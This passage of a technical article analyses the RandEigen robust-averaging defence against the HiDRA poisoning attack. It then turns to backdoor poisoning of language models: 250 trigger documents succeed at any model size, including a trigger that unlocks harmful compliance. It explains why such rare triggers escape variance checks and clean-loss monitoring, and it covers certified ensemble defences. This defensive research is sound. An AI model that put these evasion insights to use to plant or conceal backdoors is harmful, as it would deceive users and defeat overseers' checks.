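The first stopping rule replaces the threshold of the standard filter, so the server does not need to know the clean variance. It also leaves attackers without a fixed threshold to exploit, as HiDRA does by placing its outliers just below a known one. Lee and colleagues describe RandEigen as the first robust average with a dimension-independent guarantee and near-linear running time. The entropy-scoring method of 2019 already had both, but it requires knowing the scale of the clean variance.

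The image tests used 100 clients and networks with about 2¹⁸ parameters, trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST). The language test used 20 clients and fine-tuned BERT, which has about 2²⁷ parameters, to classify sentences by sentiment. The table gives the accuracy of the final models when an attacker using HiDRA controlled 20% of the clients.

| Task | Attack | Plain average | Filter in blocks | RandEigen |
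|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | None | 94.5% | 93.0% | 94.5% |
| MNIST | HiDRA | 10.0% | 9.8% | 93.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | None | 81.1% | 81.1% | 81.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST | HiDRA | 8.8% | 10.1% | 76.8% |
| BERT | None | 94.5% | 92.9% | 92.5% |
| BERT | HiDRA | 44.8% | 43.7% | 92.7% |

Without an attack, RandEigen lowered accuracy by at most 2 percentage points. It took 2 to 3 seconds per training step in the image tests, compared with 32 to 42 for the block methods. At 1,000 dimensions, it was about 15 times faster than a filter that uses the full covariance matrix, and at about 9,000 it was more than 300 times faster. It reduced the success rate of a backdoor attack on BERT from 100% to 6.6%. In ordinary training on a single dataset, it reduced the success rates of two targeted attacks from about 90% to below 5%.

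These are strong results against existing attacks, but HiDRA was designed to defeat defenses that use blocks and fixed thresholds, and RandEigen uses neither. None of the reported attacks was designed to exploit RandEigen's stopping rules. The theory also requires ε to be at most 1/12, so it does not cover the tests at ε = 0.2. The rule that stops the algorithm when (1 − 5ε)n gradients remain offers no protection there, because 1 − 5ε is zero.

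### A bound that grows as ε falls

Let σ² be the largest variance of the clean gradients in any direction. Lee and colleagues prove that the expected distance between RandEigen's output and the mean of the clean gradients is at most

√20 · (2/ε + 2) · σ.

RandEigen's error bound is 116σ at ε = 1/12 and 903σ at ε = 0.01. The paper calls the bound near-optimal because, for a fixed ε, it does not depend on the dimension. The standard filter has an error of order √ε · σ. If the constant is 1, that is 0.1σ at ε = 0.01, about 9,000 times smaller than RandEigen's bound. As the corrupted fraction ε goes to 0, the filter's bound also goes to 0, but RandEigen's goes to infinity.

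A bound of 903σ is hardly better than the guarantee of the simplest methods. With constants set to 1, the coordinate-wise median's error of √(εd) · σ exceeds 903σ only when d is above about 82 million. BERT is slightly above this threshold, and the image networks are far below it.

The algorithm almost certainly does better than this, since the large factor comes from the proof. In the proof, a vector is an inlier if it lies within about 2δ/ε of the clean mean in every direction, where δ is the stability parameter, and the bound on the final mean's error is that same distance. The certificate lemma gives a much tighter bound because it multiplies the outliers' distance by their small share of the sample.

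But the lemma requires an upper limit on the variance of the surviving points, and RandEigen's first stopping rule doesn't guarantee one. If the largest variance stays the same for one round, we know only that the last removals made little difference. According to the proof, the largest variance falls in expectation while the error is large, which is weaker than a guarantee for the particular gradients the server kept. With 100 gradients, removing even one would usually change the largest variance by more than 0.001%, so another stopping rule probably ends most runs.

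RandEigen also removes more clean points than a filter with squared scores. In the earlier example of 9,900 inliers and 100 outliers at distance 100, squared scores remove about 2 inliers in the first round, while scores proportional to distance remove about 117.

### Fewer gradients than dimensions

The theorem assumes that the clean gradients are (5ε, δ)-stable with δ = √20 · σ. The earlier sample sizes for stability were at least of order d/ε, which is about 26 million gradients for 2¹⁸ parameters at ε = 0.01. How can 100 gradients, or even 20, be enough?

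They are enough because this version of the condition is so weak that every finite set of vectors satisfies it. Lee and colleagues measure deviations from the sample's own mean and compare variances with the sample's own largest variance σ². Deleting a fraction 5ε of any set moves its mean by at most

σ · √(5ε/(1 − 5ε)),

which is 0.85σ at ε = 1/12. The condition allows 4.47σ. The same deletion can raise the average square in a direction to at most 1.72σ², and the condition allows a deviation of at least 48σ². Their experiments support the assumption, but no experiment could have contradicted it.

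The error bound still depends on the dimension through σ. Suppose the gradient noise is Gaussian with variance 1 in each of d = 2¹⁸ directions. In a sample of n = 100 gradients, the largest variance in any direction is then about (1 + √(d/n))² = 2,725, so σ is about 52. Even the standard filter's error, of order √ε · σ, would be about 23 at ε = 0.2. That is less than the random error of about 51 in the average of 100 honest gradients, but random errors partly cancel over many training steps, while an attacker can push in the same direction at every step.

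Stability in the useful sense is possible with far fewer gradients than parameters, but only if the gradient noise is concentrated in a few directions. The random error is √(R/n), where R is the effective rank of the noise, so it is no larger than √ε only if R is at most εn. With ε = 0.2, that means an effective rank of at most 20 for 100 clients and at most 4 for 20 clients.

### Rare triggers

More fundamentally, even with a perfect robust average, a bound on the average gradient limits an attacker's effect on the model as a whole but not the model's behavior on inputs that almost never occur in the clean data.

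Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text, each consisting of some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and to write normally otherwise.

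The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000. The 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens, which gives

ε = 420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016,

or 0.00016%. For the smallest model, the same documents were 0.0035% of the data. The fraction fell more than twentyfold, and the attack worked equally well.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when the backdoor made a model switch from English to German, and again in fine-tuning, where the trigger made a model comply with harmful requests it otherwise refused. In each case, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on the amount of clean data.

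A simplified model shows why this is plausible. Suppose that moving the parameters along some direction u changes the output only when the trigger is present. Clean documents don't contain the trigger, so their gradients along u are zero. If each poisoned document has a gradient of size g along u, the batch size is b and the step size is η, then N poisoned documents move the parameters by about

ηgN/b.

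The amount of clean data does not appear. In a real network the separation is imperfect, which fits the finding that further training on clean data slowly weakened the German backdoor.

A variance check could easily miss this attack. One poisoned document in a batch of 1,000 adds about g²/1,000 to the variance along u, which exceeds the largest clean variance only if g is more than about 32 times the clean standard deviation in the noisiest direction. The guarantees for the trained model don't help either, because they concern the clean loss, which does not change along u. A strongly convex clean loss would rule out u, because it would curve upwards in every direction. It would also keep the parameters close to their clean values and so limit how much behaviour on triggered inputs could change, but neural network losses are not generally strongly convex.

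The poisoned fraction ε is tiny over the whole dataset but close to 1 among the documents that contain the trigger, and no estimator can recover the clean answer from a group where nearly every example is poisoned.

### What a bound on the mean still rules out

Robust averaging still rules out attacks that need a large, coordinated shift in a single step. These include attempts to destroy a model's accuracy and many backdoor attacks in federated learning, where a malicious client can send a gradient of any size. If a robust average limits the attacker's shift to s per step, moving the parameters by a distance D at learning rate η takes at least D/(ηs) steps. The attacker then has to stay in training longer, which gives more chances of discovery.

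The language-model experiments used no defense during training, so they do not show that a filter would have failed. Random gibberish is hard to predict, so the first few poisoned documents may well have had unusually large gradients. But an attacker could choose less conspicuous text. The filter also needs a separate gradient for each document. At two bytes per parameter, one gradient of the largest model takes 26 gigabytes, and a batch of 1,000 would take 26 terabytes. A server could reduce this storage by using random projections to compress each gradient as soon as it was computed.

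Lee and colleagues warn that an attack might bias each update only slightly and still reach a malicious goal over the whole of training, and they leave such attacks to future work. They also point to an existing attack that makes poisoned examples statistically indistinguishable from clean ones in a network's representations. Defences of this kind would fail if an attack did the same for gradients.

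### How clean loss depends on ε

The fraction ε does matter for a model's ordinary performance. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, trained language models with 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text with different amounts of poison. They measured perplexity on clean text, which is the exponential of the average loss per token. Compared with a clean model trained in the same way, the relative increase was roughly

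C · ε^a,

where C and the exponent a depended on the model's size and on how far training had progressed. The exponent was generally not a whole number.

This is surprising because a smooth loss would give a = 2. Poison moves the best parameters by order ε, and the clean loss is flat at its minimum, so it rises only by order ε². Halder and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to heavy-tailed data. In their model, a learner clips extreme values at τ. Raising τ keeps more of the information in rare clean examples but gives each poisoned example more influence.

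They solve this trade-off exactly for a linear regression in which each example involves only one coordinate, and the chance that a clean example's size variable exceeds t is t^(−q). If every coordinate has plenty of clean data, clipping causes an error of order τ^(−(q−1)) and poison causes an error of order ετ. The best τ balances the two, which gives a squared error of order ε^(2−2/q). This is the square of the contamination error ε^(1−1/p) for heavy-tailed means, with q in place of p, and it comes from balancing the same two terms.

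With only a few clean examples per coordinate, a single poisoned example can dominate its coordinate. About a fraction ε of the coordinates then have a squared error of order τ², and the best achievable loss is of order ε^(q/(q+2)). For q = 2 the two rates are ε and √ε, or 0.0001 and 0.01 at ε = 0.0001. Poisoned examples do the most harm where clean data are scarce, which is also why rare triggers work.

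The link from this regression to language models rests on unproven assumptions, and Halder and colleagues did not measure whether backdoors succeeded. They also used larger poison fractions than most backdoor studies, and they caution that the law may change when ε is very small. If the law held at ε = 0.0000016, with a = 1 and C = 1, clean perplexity would rise by 0.00016%, which is too little for anyone watching the clean loss to notice a backdoor.

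### Counting poisoned examples directly

If the number of poisoned examples determines whether a backdoor works, a useful guarantee should be stated as a bound on that number. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) gives such guarantees without assuming anything about the data distribution. Its method splits the training set into separate parts, trains one model on each, and has the models vote on every token.

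Changing one training example affects only one model. At worst, that model's vote moves from the winning token to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. If the winner leads by at least 2k + 1 votes, no change to k examples can alter the result. Ghitu and Wicker call an output "stable" if no token in it can change, a sense unrelated to (ε, δ)-stability. They also certify a weaker property, that an attacker cannot produce one particular harmful output. This property can often be certified for a larger k, because many changes of wording are harmless.

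In their largest test, they trained 500 copies of a one-billion-parameter model, using 50,000 examples in total, to choose the right software tool for a request. For the median request, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to cause a different valid tool call. The ensemble chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before this training. Running all 500 models in turn on a single graphics processor raised the response time from 0.3 to 150 seconds. Retraining only the last three layers made responses about six times faster, but accuracy fell to 54% and the median guarantee to 163 examples.

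They also split a set of human preference data among 20 models. An attack that altered 10% of the data succeeded up to 49% of the time against a single model and at most 6% of the time against the ensemble. With only 20 votes, the certificates cover at most 9 changed examples, so the 6% figure is an experimental result and not a proved limit.

The number of models limits what such a vote can certify. Ruling out any effect from 250 poisoned documents requires a lead of 501 votes, and so at least 501 separately trained models. If the 260 billion tokens of the largest pretraining run were split among them, each model would get about 520 million.

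Each certificate also covers only one prompt. A guarantee for an ordinary prompt does not apply to the same prompt with a trigger added, since the models may vote differently on it. The system can take a new vote on the triggered prompt, but the winning margin may be too small to certify anything. Ghitu and Wicker list triggered backdoors among the open problems.
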